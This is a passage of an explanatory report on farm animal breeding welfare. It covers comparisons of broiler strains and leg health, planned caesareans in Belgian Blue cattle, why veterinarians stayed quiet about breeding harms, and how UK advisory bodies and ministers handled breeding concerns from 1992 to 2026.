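| Feed per kg of growth | 1.76 kg | 1.46 kg | 1.43 kg | 1.35 kg |

The slow-growing breed walked much better at either weight. But an extra 300 g mattered about as much as breed, since slow-growing birds at 2.5 kg were as likely to be lame as the best of the fast-growing breeds at 2.2 kg. Across the four breeds, 43% of males had a gait score of 3, compared with 7% of females, which grow more slowly and weigh less.

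Some results did not fit the pattern. Foot sores were rare in every breed, probably because Dixon's team kept the litter dry. Breed C did not differ significantly from the slow breed in overall mortality, and it had the fewest culls for lameness of the four breeds.

The University of Guelph in Canada ran a larger study over two years. *In pursuit of a better broiler* (Santos, Widowski and colleagues, 2022) reports on the legs of 7,216 birds from 14 strains, also identified only by letter. The researchers grouped two conventional strains together and divided the other twelve into three groups by growth rate. They used two tests that depend less on an observer's judgement than scoring gait by eye does. In one, they stood a bird in 4 cm of warm water and timed how long it took to lie down, up to ten minutes. In the other, they put a low wooden barrier between the food and the water and counted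 how often each bird crossed it in five hours.

### Same age or same weight?

The Guelph team compared the birds both ways, and the answers differed. These are the average times for which birds in the conventional and slowest-growing groups stood in the water:

| Comparison | Conventional strains | Slowest-growing strains |
|---|---|---|
| Near the first target weight (2.1 kg) | 500 seconds, at 1.7 kg | 490 seconds, at 1.9 kg |
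| Near the second target weight (3.2 kg) | 350 seconds, at 2.8 kg | 480 seconds, at 2.8 kg |
| At about 46 days old | 351 seconds, at 2.9 kg | 490 seconds, at 1.9 kg |

A company could quote the first row to defend its birds, and a campaigner could quote the third to criticise them. The third row compares birds of the same age, but the conventional ones are nearly a kilogram heavier, so it doesn't show whether their legs are weaker or they simply have more weight to carry. In the second row, the birds weighed almost the same, but the conventional ones still lay down about two minutes sooner, although they were two weeks younger. So at heavier weights something besides weight was affecting them. Santos and colleagues suspect body shape, because a large breast moves a bird's centre of gravity forward.

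Neither comparison is simply the correct one. Breeders selected for weight at a given age, so adjusting for weight removes part of the effect of breeding. Comparing birds at equal weight is fairer for a buyer who wants a chicken of a certain size, but it compares younger birds with older ones, and age alone may make them behave differently. It also doesn't measure how many days a bird spends lame before it reaches that weight.

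*Slower growth, indoor environmental enrichment, or covered veranda access* (2026) shows how housing complicates this further. It compares slower-growing Redbro broilers with two groups of Ross 308s, one with enriched indoor pens and the other with a covered veranda. At 32 days old, the Redbros walked better than both groups. At similar weights, they still walked better than the Ross 308s in enriched pens, but not better than those with a veranda. The veranda may have helped the Ross 308s' legs. But no Redbros had a veranda, so the experiment can't show whether they would have walked better than the Ross 308s if both had one.

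Birds that walk well can also have abnormal leg bones. *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics* (2022) found that slower-growing birds at 2.3 kg had better gaits than fast-growing ones but more abnormalities in the growth plates of their leg bones, though leg disorders were rare in both.

### The industry's objections

The Guelph team published a summary in September 2020, before peer review. In its *Assessment of University of Guelph Breed Study Initial Findings* (2020), the campaign group Compassion in World Farming took the summary as confirmation that breeding mainly for production harms chickens. The National Chicken Council, the US industry's trade association, replied that nobody should draw conclusions from a summary, and complained that it had repeatedly asked for the full report without getting it. WATTAgNet's *The poultry industry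 reacts to landmark welfare report* (2020) covers the dispute. The complaint was reasonable at the time, but became much weaker when the detailed papers began to appear.

The Council's doubts about the method have lasted longer. It questioned whether results from small, solid-walled research pens would apply to commercial sheds with advanced ventilation. The Scottish trial is open to a similar doubt because its birds had about 80% more space than is usual in Britain. Dixon accepted that different standards of care could change how much the breeds differed, and called for large studies on commercial farms. But her birds' good conditions are more likely to have reduced lameness than caused it, and the fast breeds were slightly less lame than those in earlier farm surveys.

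Farm studies have since answered part of the objection. Baxter, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type*, followed Ross 308s and Redbros on six commercial farms for 17 production cycles. They studied behaviour on two of those farms and found that the Redbros consistently walked better from the fourth week onwards.

The Council also asked whether giving all the strains the same feed, and incubating their eggs in the same way, had affected the results. Giving each strain its own ideal feed would have changed breed and feed together, which was the original problem. But no single feed suits every bird, and Guelph's was formulated for slow growth. If it had left the fast-growing conventional birds short of nutrients for their bones, they would have had weak legs for a reason that does not apply on farms. Their leg bones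 were at least as strong as those of the slower strains, which suggests that this did not happen. Dixon used ordinary commercial feed, and her fast breeds were also lamer.

Aviagen, which sells the Ross 308, gave a different view. Its North American president, Marc de Beer, said that most of the traits in the Guelph study showed "relatively small differences", and that mortality did not differ at all. Cobb-Vantress declined to comment. The first row of the standing times shows that de Beer was right about some measures. Tina Widowski, one of the study's leaders, also credited the industry with tackling earlier skeletal and heart problems, which few of her birds had. But the differences in the Scottish trial were not small. There, 4% of the slow breed were lame, compared with 16–27% of the fast breeds, and birds from two of the three fast breeds died or needed culling at about twice the slow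 breed's rate.

Neither side mentioned that a bad batch of chicks can look like a bad breed, which may be a more serious problem. In *Effects of strain and stocking density on leg health* (2024), 12.5% of JA757s at the higher stocking density died or needed culling, more than in any other group. The same slow-growing strain had done very well in Scotland. Most of the losses came in the first ten days, and the researchers attributed them to the uneven quality of the chicks on arrival. The Scottish trial used two batches of each breed and Guelph used up to three, which gives some protection against this problem, but not much.

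### Who paid, and who supplied the birds

Breeding companies generally keep their own comparisons private, so someone else had to pay for published ones. In 1993 the Farm Animal Welfare Council called welfare research a "public good" that the government had a duty to carry out, although it also wanted industry to contribute. Savory and Rutter worked at institutes of the Agricultural and Food Research Council, a public body, and much of the later turkey research came from one of those institutes. It is unclear which companies bred the birds in those experiments, or whether they had any say over publication. The companies probably had less at stake than in a comparison of breeds, because the hunger tests compared rations and the 1991 turkey trial compared injections, so no company's birds could lose to a competitor's.

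Welfare organisations paid for much of the strain research. The RSPCA allocated a grant from the Farm Animal Welfare Forum to the Scottish trial, which followed the RSPCA's own protocol. Dixon declared that the funders had no role in collecting or analysing the data, and published the data with the paper. The RSPCA drew much stronger conclusions from the trial than she did. It wrote that many chickens of the fast-growing breeds could be considered to have a life not worth living, and called for legislation.

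The Guelph research received $1 million from the Global Animal Partnership, a university research programme and Ontario's agriculture ministry, according to the University of Guelph's *U of G Broiler Chicken Study Could Help Improve Animal Welfare* (2020). The Partnership is an American welfare label with close links to the grocer Whole Foods Market. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes include farm animal welfare, recommended giving the Partnership $515,000 for the research. The Partnership was not neutral, because it had already promised in 2016 to replace breeds with poor welfare by 2024, according to Global Animal Partnership's *GAP Provides Funding for University of Guelph Study*. A finding that growth rate made no difference would have been awkward for it. Yet the researchers published results that did not suit the Partnership, including the finding that conventional birds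 stood in water for as long as the slowest-growing ones.

Researchers could get the birds more easily than the companies' data. Dixon's chicks came from commercial hatcheries. For the Guelph study, breeding companies provided the animals and advised on their care, according to Humane Society International, a campaign group. The researchers therefore depended partly on the companies, and a shortage of fertile eggs limited the testing of two strains. Neither Dixon nor the RSPCA mentions any right for the breeding companies to block publication. The terms at Guelph are less clear, but unfavourable results were published, so the companies either had no such right or did not use it.

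The companies kept their anonymity because, the RSPCA explained, it did not intend to single out any breed. Readers know that the Ross 308, Cobb 500 and Hubbard Flex all took part, but not which of them had 17 birds culled for lameness and which had one. Farmers therefore cannot use the result to choose between them, and no company is held accountable for the 17 culls.

Researchers who work with meat producers, which buy chicks instead of breeding them, have been more open about which strains they studied. Baxter's study, which has co-authors from the producer Moy Park, names both of its strains. *Mortality risk on farm and during transport* (Forseth, Moe and colleagues, 2023) also names its strains. It uses records of 64.7 million Norwegian broilers, and its lead author works for the producer Norsk Kylling. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* (Al-Saeedi, Thøfner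 and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author from the Danish producer Rose Poultry, names its strains too. These firms make their money from chickens, so their staff are not outside detectors, but they have farm records that university scientists lack and less reason to protect a particular strain's reputation.

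## What did veterinarians see, and what kept them from saying it?

Farm vets know many farms, which often do not share records with one another, while the producers' staff who worked on those studies know their own flocks. A farmer calls the vet when a cow cannot calve or a shed is losing too many birds, and the vet treats the live animals and does post-mortems on some of the dead ones. If one breed has the same problem on good and bad farms, with different feed and housing, the vet has a rough version of the comparison that welfare scientists made in pens. Vets can also correct a farmer's impression of the herd. The Union of European Veterinary Practitioners notes, in a paper on dairy cows in its *Library archive*, that some farmers underestimate how many of their cows are lame.

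Vets mostly see animals that somebody thought worth a fee, which rules out the individual lame broiler. They may not know how many healthy animals of each breed their clients keep, so they cannot easily turn cases into rates. Neither problem much affects the detection of difficult births in cattle, because a cow is worth saving and every caesarean leaves a bill and a scar. Vets who worked with Belgian Blue cattle operated at nine calvings out of ten, and could see without statistics that something was wrong with the breed.

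### A breed that depends on surgery

Belgian Blues are "double-muscled". A mutation disables myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth. An animal that inherits the mutation from both parents grows extra muscle fibres, especially in the hindquarters and shoulders. Farmers had known of such cattle for over a century, but the animals stayed rare because so many births went wrong, according to *Welfare of beef cattle*, a European Food Safety Authority opinion.

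In the 1950s butchers began to pay high prices for double-muscled cattle. Roger Hanset, a Liège geneticist who helped develop the Belgian Blue, recalled that the animals "fulfilled the butcher's dream" (quoted in *How they breed Belgian Blue cattle*, 2010). At about the same time, vets began to perform caesareans on cattle, which let them deliver the calves alive. According to *Breeding Blues* (Sandøe, Theut and Denwood, 2018), breeders could now choose bulls that were certain to pass on the mutation, and artificial insemination let those bulls sire calves in more herds. Belgium formally established the breed in 1973.

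Vets were therefore involved in this harm as well as witnessing it, because the breed could not have spread without their operation. They did not need anyone's approval to use it routinely. The Farm Animal Welfare Council pointed out in 2004 that a veterinary medicine needs evidence of safety before it goes on sale, but vets can bring a new clinical technique into commercial practice without any formal review.

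The calves need surgery because the mutation enlarges the calf and narrows its mother's pelvic opening, which is about 10% smaller in double-muscled cows than in ordinary Charolais cows. Male Belgian Blue calves weigh 47 kg at birth on average and females about 44 kg, according to The Brussels Times' *How the Belgian Blue became a heavyweight champion*. A Belgian Blue's first calf weighs 9.0% as much as its mother, compared with 7.5% in Holsteins. For later calves the figures are 8.3% and 6.5%, which makes the Belgian Blue calf 28% heavier relative to its mother. Its muscular hindquarters and shoulders make the fit even tighter.

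Fiems, de Campeneere and colleagues studied 493 calvings in a research institute's double-muscled herd in *Relationship between dam and calf characteristics with regard to dystocia* (2001). The herd's caesarean rate is close to the rate Wageningen researchers give for Dutch farms in *Second evaluation "Bewust Natuurlijk Luxe" project completed*. Sandøe and colleagues report much lower rates for Denmark.

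| Cattle | Period | Calvings by caesarean |
|---|---|---|
| Double-muscled research herd (Fiems and colleagues) | published 2001 | 89.5% |
| Belgian Blue and Dutch Improved Red-and-White, Netherlands (WUR) | 2014 | 85–90% |
| Belgian Blue, Denmark (Sandøe and colleagues) | 1990s, to 1998 | over 50% |
| The same Danish breed, renamed Danish Blue | 2010–2012 | 6–9% |
| Simmental, Blonde, Charolais and Limousin, Denmark | 2010–2012 | under 1% |

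How much a planned caesarean harms a cow is debatable. It spares her a long, obstructed labour, but it can leave pain, infection and scar tissue, and it lowers her chance of conceiving again. Many of these cows have the operation more than once, but the European Food Safety Authority's experts knew of no published study of what repeated caesareans do to cattle, and had to infer the risks from research on women. Vets who operate on the same cows year after year would be the obvious people to study this.

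### What a television film changed

In 1991 the Farm Animal Welfare Council expressed concern that breeding had left Belgian Blues unable to give birth naturally without unacceptable pain. In the mid-1990s the Swedish government tried to ban the breed, but the European Court ruled that a ban would break EU law on the free movement of goods, which covers recognised breeds of cattle.

Denmark made more progress without a ban. Its Belgian Blue breeders were a small group, some of them almost hobbyists, who mainly produced semen for dairy cows. Some people in the breed association were already worried about the caesareans when, in May 1998, a television documentary showed two vets performing a preventive caesarean on one cow and the rows of surgical scars on another. Somebody reported the first cow's owner to the police. The Veterinary Health Council heard the case and concluded that he had not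 broken the law, but it wrote to the Ministry of Justice that continuing to breed animals with foreseeable birth difficulties was ethically problematic.

Under strong pressure from its parent organisation, the breed association sent the minister a plan less than three weeks after the broadcast. The association aimed to cut the caesarean rate from about 50% to about 10% in five to ten years by choosing bulls whose calves were born more easily, keeping pregnant cows leaner and banning routine preventive caesareans. It reported its progress to the Danish Council for Animal Ethics until 2013.

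The caesarean rate fell much faster than breeding could have reduced it. Based on Sandøe and colleagues' odds ratios, the odds of a caesarean fell more than twelvefold between 1990–97 and 1998–99, and then roughly halved. A cow carries her calf for nine months, so a bull chosen on the day the plan reached the minister would have had no calves until the spring of 1999. Most of the early fall must have had another cause, probably that vets and farmers were waiting to see whether a cow could calve by herself. If so, many of the earlier operations had been unnecessary. Stillbirths did not change significantly, which is evidence against the fear that waiting would kill calves.

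A less flattering explanation is that the breeders changed what they reported. Recorded births peaked in 1999 at about four times the 1990 figure, then fell back. If breeders had begun to report easy births they had previously left out, the caesarean rate would have dropped even if just as many cows had the operation. The researchers also had to discard almost a third of the records, and they do not treat their result as conclusive. But it would take a lot of misreporting to produce the whole of such a large fall and sustain it for 14 years.

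Other countries have found it harder. Dutch breeding organisations set a goal of 50–60% natural births by 2035, and between 2019 and 2023 their project measured the pelvises of cows from 258 breeders. Belgian Blue breeders hardly used the results to choose bulls, except to avoid some with very narrow pelvises. The Wageningen researchers now expect 32% natural births at most, although a few breeders have already reached the original goal. In *Challenges towards natural calving in double-muscled cattle in the Netherlands*, Huijbregts found that economics could hardly be farmers' main motive for changing.

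At an international breeders' conference in 2011, the Belgian representatives were reportedly the only ones who saw no reason for concern. The Danes had at first often dismissed the fuss as sensationalism, but they then cut their formal ties with the Belgian organisation and renamed the breed. Belgian Blue breeders now select bulls for easier calving, but about 90% of calvings are still planned caesareans. The European Food Safety Authority advises against breeding from animals with two copies of the mutation, which would rule out nearly every Belgian Blue. Italy's Marchigiana breeders had already adopted that rule for their own cattle after seeing the harm two copies did.

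### What the profession's organisations asked for

The Federation of Veterinarians of Europe represents more than 330,000 vets through 46 national associations (Collins 2026, *Animal Welfare*). In 1999, a year after the Danish film, it adopted a resolution on selective breeding, which the Farm Animal Welfare Council quotes at length. The federation warned that breeding could make natural mating or birth difficult or impossible, stop animals behaving naturally, and make them more likely to suffer disease, disability or early death. It also warned that a breed might become impossible to maintain by natural means.

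That describes the Belgian Blue accurately, but the federation's request was mild. It urged governments and the European Commission "to consider the introduction of measures" to protect animals from these risks, while preserving the "unique characteristics and genetic advantages" of European breeds. The Belgian Blue's unique characteristic is the muscling that causes the risks, so a government could have done nothing about the breed and still claimed to have followed the resolution.

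The profession has been blunter about dogs. FECAVA and FVE's *Position Paper on breeding healthy dogs* (2018) put health and welfare before looks. According to BSAVA's *News from FECAVA* (2018), the paper asked vets to report corrective surgery, avoid routine caesareans and stop treating extreme traits such as snoring as normal. All three requests would apply equally well to double-muscled cattle. The practitioners' archive includes the dog paper and others on cloning and lame dairy cows, but none on double-muscled cattle or fast-growing chickens.

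In May 2026 the British Veterinary Association (BVA) and the British Veterinary Poultry Association called for an end to cages for laying hens, after a funded transition of at least five years (eFeedLink, *UK vets call for ban on use of cages for hens*, 2026). Adrian Knoetze, the poultry association's junior vice president, said in the BVA announcement that a ban was reasonable "with the market transitioning to non-caged systems".

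Knoetze had been more cautious about breeds. In February 2026, 18 food brands, including KFC and Nando's, left a pledge to move away from faster-growing chickens and joined a new industry forum. The RSPCA called fast growth the biggest single welfare issue. Webb (2026) reports in *Row breaks out over 'disastrous' chicken welfare plan* that Knoetze backed the forum and argued that concentrating on slower-growing breeds risked neglecting bird management, shed conditions and staff training. Those things do matter, but slow-growing birds walked better in the Scottish trial, where every breed had the same care, so better management does not remove the case for changing the breed.

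Few people involved in the debate seem to dispute the science. *Stakeholder views on shifting UK chicken meat production to slower-growing broilers* (2025) is based on interviews with 30 people familiar with the pledge. According to the Royal Veterinary College, they generally agreed with the evidence on slower-growing strains. The British Poultry Council, an industry body, partly funded the study.

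### Who pays the vet

UK Hospitality, which represents restaurants, released Knoetze's comments on the forum. This shows how close poultry vets are to the businesses they advise, though not that anyone paid for his opinion. In evidence to the Animal Welfare Committee about stunning, BVA and BVPA described the poultry association's 230-odd members as "working within the poultry industry". A poultry vet who publicly criticised the big companies' birds could run out of clients, whereas a cattle vet who annoys one farmer still has others.

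Caesarean fees give vets a more direct interest in staying quiet. A practice that attends 1,000 double-muscled calvings a year would perform about 900 caesareans at the Belgian rate and 60–90 at the recent Danish one. It would lose more than 800 operations if its clients bred cows that could calve unaided. The evidence that such fees have kept vets quiet is circumstantial, and a vet may have good clinical reasons to operate. An emergency caesarean on an exhausted cow is likely to hurt more than a planned one. Surgery may well be the kindest choice for the individual cow, but it also lets the farmer breed another like her, and a vet's duty to the patient gives little guidance about breeding.

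Doing caesareans routinely also makes them look less harmful. In *Pre‐operative and Operative Difficulties During Bovine Caesarean Section in Belgium*, Kolkman, Opsomer and colleagues (2010) asked vets from Ghent University's clinic to fill in a questionnaire right after each caesarean. Belgian Blues had fewer severe problems before surgery than other breeds, most probably because the vets operated so early in labour. Calves delivered early are also lively at birth, according to *Double Muscling in Cattle*. The harm is in how often the cows need the operation, so a vet who judged the breed by how each operation went would think it was doing well. People who have only worked with Belgian Blues may no longer find the frequency strange.

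The Animal Welfare Committee suspected something similar in 2026, when it wrote that stakeholders "may have become habituated" to possible harms to individual animals. It meant everyone in the trade, not just vets, and was discussing modern breeding technologies rather than inherited defects. But it counts caesareans among the assisted reproductive technologies, and it names veterinary surgeons among the people who should explicitly consider an animal's welfare before using any breeding technology.

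One survey comes closer to measuring what vets overlook, though it covers American vets and cattle in general. In 2021, 24% of them did not report giving anti-inflammatory painkillers when performing caesareans. Cows not given pain relief behave afterwards as if they are in pain.

Confidentiality explains less of the vets' silence. A vet cannot normally name a client's farm without permission, but can publish totals, as the Ghent vets did. Confidentiality matters more in poultry, where so few companies supply the birds that even an anonymous account may identify the company.

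### Insiders with a duty to speak

The American and European veterinary associations jointly declared that vets with the right expertise can be "highly qualified, independent evaluators" for farm assurance schemes, according to dvm360's *AVMA, FVE release joint statements on key issues facing veterinary medicine*. Vets have a duty to animals that a breeding company's sales staff do not, but enforcement is weak. In 2004 Britain's regulator, the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, told vets to put welfare first when using artificial breeding techniques, yet it had no routine way to check whether they did.

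The Danish case suggests that who employs a vet matters more than the professional oath. The two vets in the film were doing a lawful job for a client. The Veterinary Health Council, which was advising on a legal case rather than treating a client's cow, did question whether anyone should breed such animals, but only after the broadcast. State vets and meat inspectors, who also belong to the European federation, are like the Council in that farmers do not hire them. It makes sense to count them as outside detectors, and a practising farm vet as an insider with unusually good evidence.

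Vets' evidence can reach the public without requiring them to be brave. Under the Scandinavian recording schemes, a vet can log a case of mastitis without accusing a client. Caesareans would be easier to count than mastitis, since a vet performs and bills for every one. Yet the European Food Safety Authority found little recent information on whether the caesarean rate in Belgian Blues is rising or falling.

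## What did UK and EU advisory reports find, and what did governments do?

In 1997 the Farm Animal Welfare Council, Britain's official adviser on farm animals, asked the cattle industry to record every caesarean that followed an embryo transfer and to send the figures each year to the agriculture departments. The request appears with others on breeding from the same decade in an appendix to the Council's *FAWC Report on the Welfare Implications of Animal Breeding and Breeding Technologies* (2004). The Council could describe a harm and propose a remedy, but it had no power to enforce its proposals and had to wait for ministers or companies to act.

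### How Britain came to have official advisers

Ruth Harrison, a British campaigner, published *Animal Machines* in 1964. The book described battery cages, veal crates and crowded broiler sheds. The outcry led the government to appoint a committee under the zoologist Francis Rogers Brambell to examine the conditions of intensively farmed livestock. The Brambell Committee reported in 1965 that an animal should at least have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs. In 1968 Parliament made it an offence to cause farm livestock unnecessary pain or distress, and gave ministers powers to make welfare regulations and issue codes.

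Ministers had asked Brambell about housing, not breeding, and more floor space does little for a chicken whose legs cannot carry it.

The UK government set up the Farm Animal Welfare Council in 1979 to continually review the welfare of animals on farms, at markets, in transit and at slaughter, and to advise ministers on legal or other changes. The Council could choose its own topics within that remit without waiting for a minister's request, but it could not inspect a farm, demand a breeding company's figures or oblige a minister to reply. It usually studied one topic at a time and spent two or three years on each report. In 2011, after a review of public bodies, the government replaced it with an expert committee of Defra, the environment and farming department.

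The Farm Animal Welfare Council dated its first discussion of breeding to 1991, but its successor, the Farm Animal Welfare Committee, cites a press notice from January 1989 about calving in Belgian Blue cattle. Even if the earlier date is right, the Council had existed for about ten years before it warned about breeding. From 1992 onwards, it raised some concern about breeding in every report it wrote on a species.

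### What the Council found between 1992 and 1998

In its 1992 report on broilers, the Council called the level of leg problems "unacceptable". It listed selection for strong, well-formed legs among the main remedies. It acknowledged that the industry had already begun this selection, but judged the change "too slow and long-term". It told the industry to reduce the number and severity of leg problems, promised to look again in five years, and warned that it might then recommend legislation.

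That threat was about as strong as an advisory committee can make, but it had little effect. The Council had given no figure for how much improvement would be sufficient. In its 2004 report, twelve years later, it was still asking for proof that broilers' legs had improved, and it did not ask for a law.

In 1995 the Council knew of evidence that heavy breeding male turkeys suffered painful joint disease, and it thought that breeders had taken some of them "beyond the limit of acceptability". It said breeders should not select for more weight until they had improved the birds' legs. In 1997 it suggested that laying-hen breeding companies might inadvertently have made feather pecking and cannibalism worse, although American evidence showed that selection could substantially reduce both.

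The dairy report of December 1997 contained the clearest rule, that breeding companies should select first for health, to reduce lameness, mastitis and infertility, and only then for more milk. It added that they should not produce cows that needed above-average care to stay well. Nobody adopted the rule in that form, but the dairy industry moved towards it. By 2004 it had a national index for ranking bulls that counted longevity as well as milk. The Council judged that year that the indexes then in use were at best holding health steady rather than improving it. The national index now also includes lameness and mastitis.

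The 1998 report on broiler breeders had the least effect. The Council expected the birds' hunger to get worse if selection for fast growth continued. It said that the long-term solution was to change the strains, and that companies should moderate their demand for ever faster growth in the meantime. Companies did not do so, and the time broilers needed to reach market weight fell from 60 days in the 1970s to 35 by 2012. Farms still ration the parent birds' feed.

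### The idea of a standing committee

The Council also wanted a permanent body, because breeding is continuous and a report every few years was not enough to monitor it. It first made the case to a committee chaired by the Cambridge theologian Michael Banner. John Gummer, then agriculture minister, had asked Banner to lead an inquiry into the ethics of "emerging technologies" in farm animal breeding, as recorded in *Animal breeding techniques* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The inquiry's remit did not cover ordinary selective breeding.

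The Council said in evidence in 1993 that researchers who used animals had to show the Home Office that the likely benefits justified the suffering, but that no comparable law applied once a technique moved from the laboratory to commercial farming. It proposed that each new technique be monitored for four to five years after its release, and that an independent body weigh the welfare harms and benefits of using it commercially.

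Genetically modified animals had much more protection than ordinarily bred ones. Under the rules described in the Council's 2004 report, a laboratory could apply to release the second generation of a modified animal's offspring only after submitting acceptable welfare records covering an animal's full natural lifespan, while ordinary breeding had no such requirement.

The Banner Committee agreed that an independent body was needed, and in 1995 it recommended a standing committee. Its best-known example was a hypothetical programme to breed pigs with reduced sentience and little inclination to behave as pigs normally do. The committee thought breeding such pigs would be wrong even if they were as content as any others, because it would treat animals as raw material. It also remarked that ordinary selection, which it had not been asked about, could have "highly objectionable side effects".

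Ministers left the proposal for a standing committee undecided. In April 1995 Angela Browning told Parliament that the government was considering whether existing committees could do the work (Hansard, 1995). In February 1997 she reported significant progress, mainly that the Farm Animal Welfare Council had adopted Banner's principles and arranged to liaise with the committee on animal experiments (Hansard, 1997). That June Jeff Rooker, a minister in the new Labour government, said that much had been done and that he would consider what more was needed (Hansard, 1997).

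Official advisers kept repeating the proposal. In 1998, after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, the Council asked for a national standing committee to oversee cloning. The government published its reply in August 2002, more than three and a half years later, according to Hansard (2003). It did not rule the committee out. Also in 2002, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, another official advisory body, recommended a new strategic body to examine genetic biotechnology in farm animals.

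### The 2004 report and the 2007 reply

By 2004 the Council thought people debating new technologies were missing the main problem. Some of the most serious and extensive harms on farms came from conventional breeding, so the Council wanted one committee to cover it as well as the new technologies.

The Council's proposed Animal Breeding Committee would have an independent chair, lay members and at least one molecular geneticist. Members might serve for five years, because breeding problems last longer than an ordinary inquiry. They would evaluate every breeding technology before and during its commercial use, advise on gaps in the law, and consider ethical objections even where nobody could measure any harm. The Council said the committee could address companies' worries about secrecy by signing binding confidentiality agreements, as academics who analysed breeding companies' data already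 did.

The Council proposed two kinds of monitoring to give such a committee the data it would need. One would follow the first farms to use a new type of animal or technique, normally for at least five years. The other would track specified welfare problems on farms in general and collect enough information about conditions there to separate genetic causes from environmental ones. Breeders would contribute their own data for independent analysis. The Council expected this to reveal problems when they first appeared rather than, "as is often the case, many years after they develop".

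The Council did not discuss a weakness in the first kind of monitoring. A chicken strain can keep its name for decades while the birds change a little every year, so there may never be a launch from which to count the five years. The broader system would have been more likely to detect the slow changes that caused most of the harm.

The government replied in July 2007, three years after the report. Ministers accepted one of the eight recommendations, partly accepted three and rejected four, according to *Government Response to the FAWC Report on the Welfare Implications* (Carter, 2007), a summary in the journal *Animal Welfare*.

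| The Council's recommendation (2004) | Government's reply (2007) |
|---|---|
| 1. Set up a standing committee on breeding | Rejected |
| 2. Have it advise on gaps in the law | Partly accepted |
| 3. Have it consider ethical questions even without measurable harm | Rejected |
| 4. Have it evaluate every breeding technology before and during commercial use | Rejected |
| 5. Monitor farms that first use new breeds or techniques, normally for at least five years | Partly accepted |
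| 6. Set up surveillance of welfare problems linked to breeding | Partly accepted |
| 7. Close loopholes that could let in modified or cloned animals | Rejected |
| 8. Sponsor research and training on how to keep new types of animal | Accepted |

Carter describes the replies by subject and does not number them. The third and fourth recommendations must be among those rejected, because both assigned work to the committee that ministers had declined to create, and because the totals add up only if both were rejected.

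The government accepted in full the recommendation that industry work out how to care for demanding new types of animal, but this placed no limit on how demanding those animals could become. In partly accepting other recommendations, ministers agreed that more could be done with existing data and pointed to schemes already under way, such as one that recorded pigs' health. But without the standing committee, nobody was responsible for using the data to assess particular strains.

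Ministers refused the committee, saying that it had no clear role and that its cost would be disproportionate. They also argued that too much regulation might hold back innovation and make British breeders less competitive, and that an EU-wide approach might suit an international industry better. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee shared the worry about competition. In 2012 it warned that stricter rules could drive companies abroad, where the welfare problem would continue without any British influence over it.

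The government also considered it extremely unlikely that a harmful breeding technique would be widely adopted commercially in the UK. For exotic techniques, that prediction has held up fairly well. In 2004 the Council was worried about a procedure for collecting eggs from calves and lambs only a few weeks old, which was already in commercial use in Australia. By 2012 its successor accepted that the procedure had not become commonplace. But ordinary selection, which had been widely adopted long before, produced lame broilers and hungry broiler breeders.

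### The industry's code as an answer

Jeff Rooker, the minister who announced the reply, had told Parliament ten years earlier that he was considering what more the Banner report required. In the press release from Defra (2007), he said that existing law, the industry's growing recognition of welfare and "a new EU-wide breeding code" already covered the rejected recommendations.

The law Rooker referred to included the directive's breeding rules, which, as far as the Council knew, no one had ever used successfully against a breeding procedure. The code he cited in 2007 as a reason for not accepting the Council's proposals was Code-EFABAR, the European Code of Good Practice for Farm Animal Breeding and Reproduction. It grew out of EU-funded workshops that an industry body had started in 2000, where breeders met scientists and economists. In 2004 the Council welcomed the project but pointed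 out that industry led such initiatives, so they did not meet the need for independence that Banner, the biotechnology commission and the Council itself had all identified.

Code-EFABAR is a voluntary code that many European breeding companies have adopted, including some that operate in Britain. It is revised every three years. Animal health and welfare is one of its six areas, alongside environmental sustainability, genetic diversity, efficient use of resources, food safety and product quality. The code promotes "balanced breeding", defined as a sustainable compromise between animals' health and welfare, their environmental impact and the quality and quantity of what they produce. That aim is reasonable, but the definition does not specify how much lameness or hunger is too much, so two companies could strike very different compromises and both claim to follow the code.

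In 2012 the Farm Animal Welfare Committee wrote that the code of conduct for breeders "encompasses the recommendations for robust surveillance" that the Council made in 2004. This gave the code too much credit, because the Council had asked for a system that measured welfare problems on farms and for independent analysis of the results, and the code provides neither.

### The reports of 2012 and 2026

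Ministers had asked the advisers to do the standing committee's work themselves, which led to the 2012 opinion. It was more favourable to the industry than any earlier report. The Committee congratulated breeding companies on their progress. It reported that health, welfare, fertility and fitness now made up about two thirds of the emphasis in broiler breeding, and that broilers were reaching market weight sooner without this causing more deaths.

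The evidence behind this came mostly from the industry. The opinion lists 13 organisations that provided information and help. Nine are companies, including Aviagen, Hendrix Genetics and the Pig Improvement Company, and none is a farm animal campaign group. The two-thirds figure may well be right, but it describes how much weight breeders give each trait in their calculations, not how many birds are lame.

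Even so, the Committee made its own criticisms. It asked whether breeders had pushed hens too far if many had brittle bones after laying 300 eggs, and whether a broiler that grows fast because it spends much of the day lying down still behaves as a chicken should. It thought such practices had "gone beyond what is acceptable", and it declared planned caesareans unacceptable. It also wanted government to "consider anew" how to assess new genetic material, with rigorous scientific and ethical evaluation. The rejected committee would have done much of this work.

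The Committee was more timid about the hunger of broiler breeders than its predecessor, the Council, which had told companies in 1998 to breed for birds that would not suffer prolonged hunger. In 2012 the Committee accepted that the birds were often hungry, but wanted more research before drawing firm conclusions about how rationing affected their welfare. Scientists had been publishing experiments on this question since 1993.

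The next review came more than 13 years later. The Animal Welfare Committee sent its opinion to government in February 2026, and Defra published it in April. The Committee had much broader evidence this time, including a systematic review of 405 papers and the views of campaign groups and academics as well as companies. It found that breeders had made real progress on health, fertility and longevity, but much less on behaviour. Because breeders can now select young animals by their DNA, a mistake can spread through a national herd faster than before. The 2004 proposals had been meant to ensure that such unintended effects were assessed, but the Committee saw "a current lack of assessment or analysis" of them.

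The government had also not kept its own guidance up to date. England last made major updates to its welfare codes for turkeys in 1987, sheep in 2000 and cattle in 2003. The Committee concluded that many of the codes no longer reflected modern breeding. It asked for updated codes, legal protection for farmed fish (which its predecessor had recommended in 2014), a national gene bank, and a review of breeding at least every five years.

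The Council took no side on the most disputed question, the welfare merits of fast- and slow-growing breeds. It wrote that stakeholders disagreed and that, in any case, management should suit the type of animal. This conclusion is weak, because trials had by then compared strains under the same care. In 1998, with less evidence, the Council had told companies to restrain growth.

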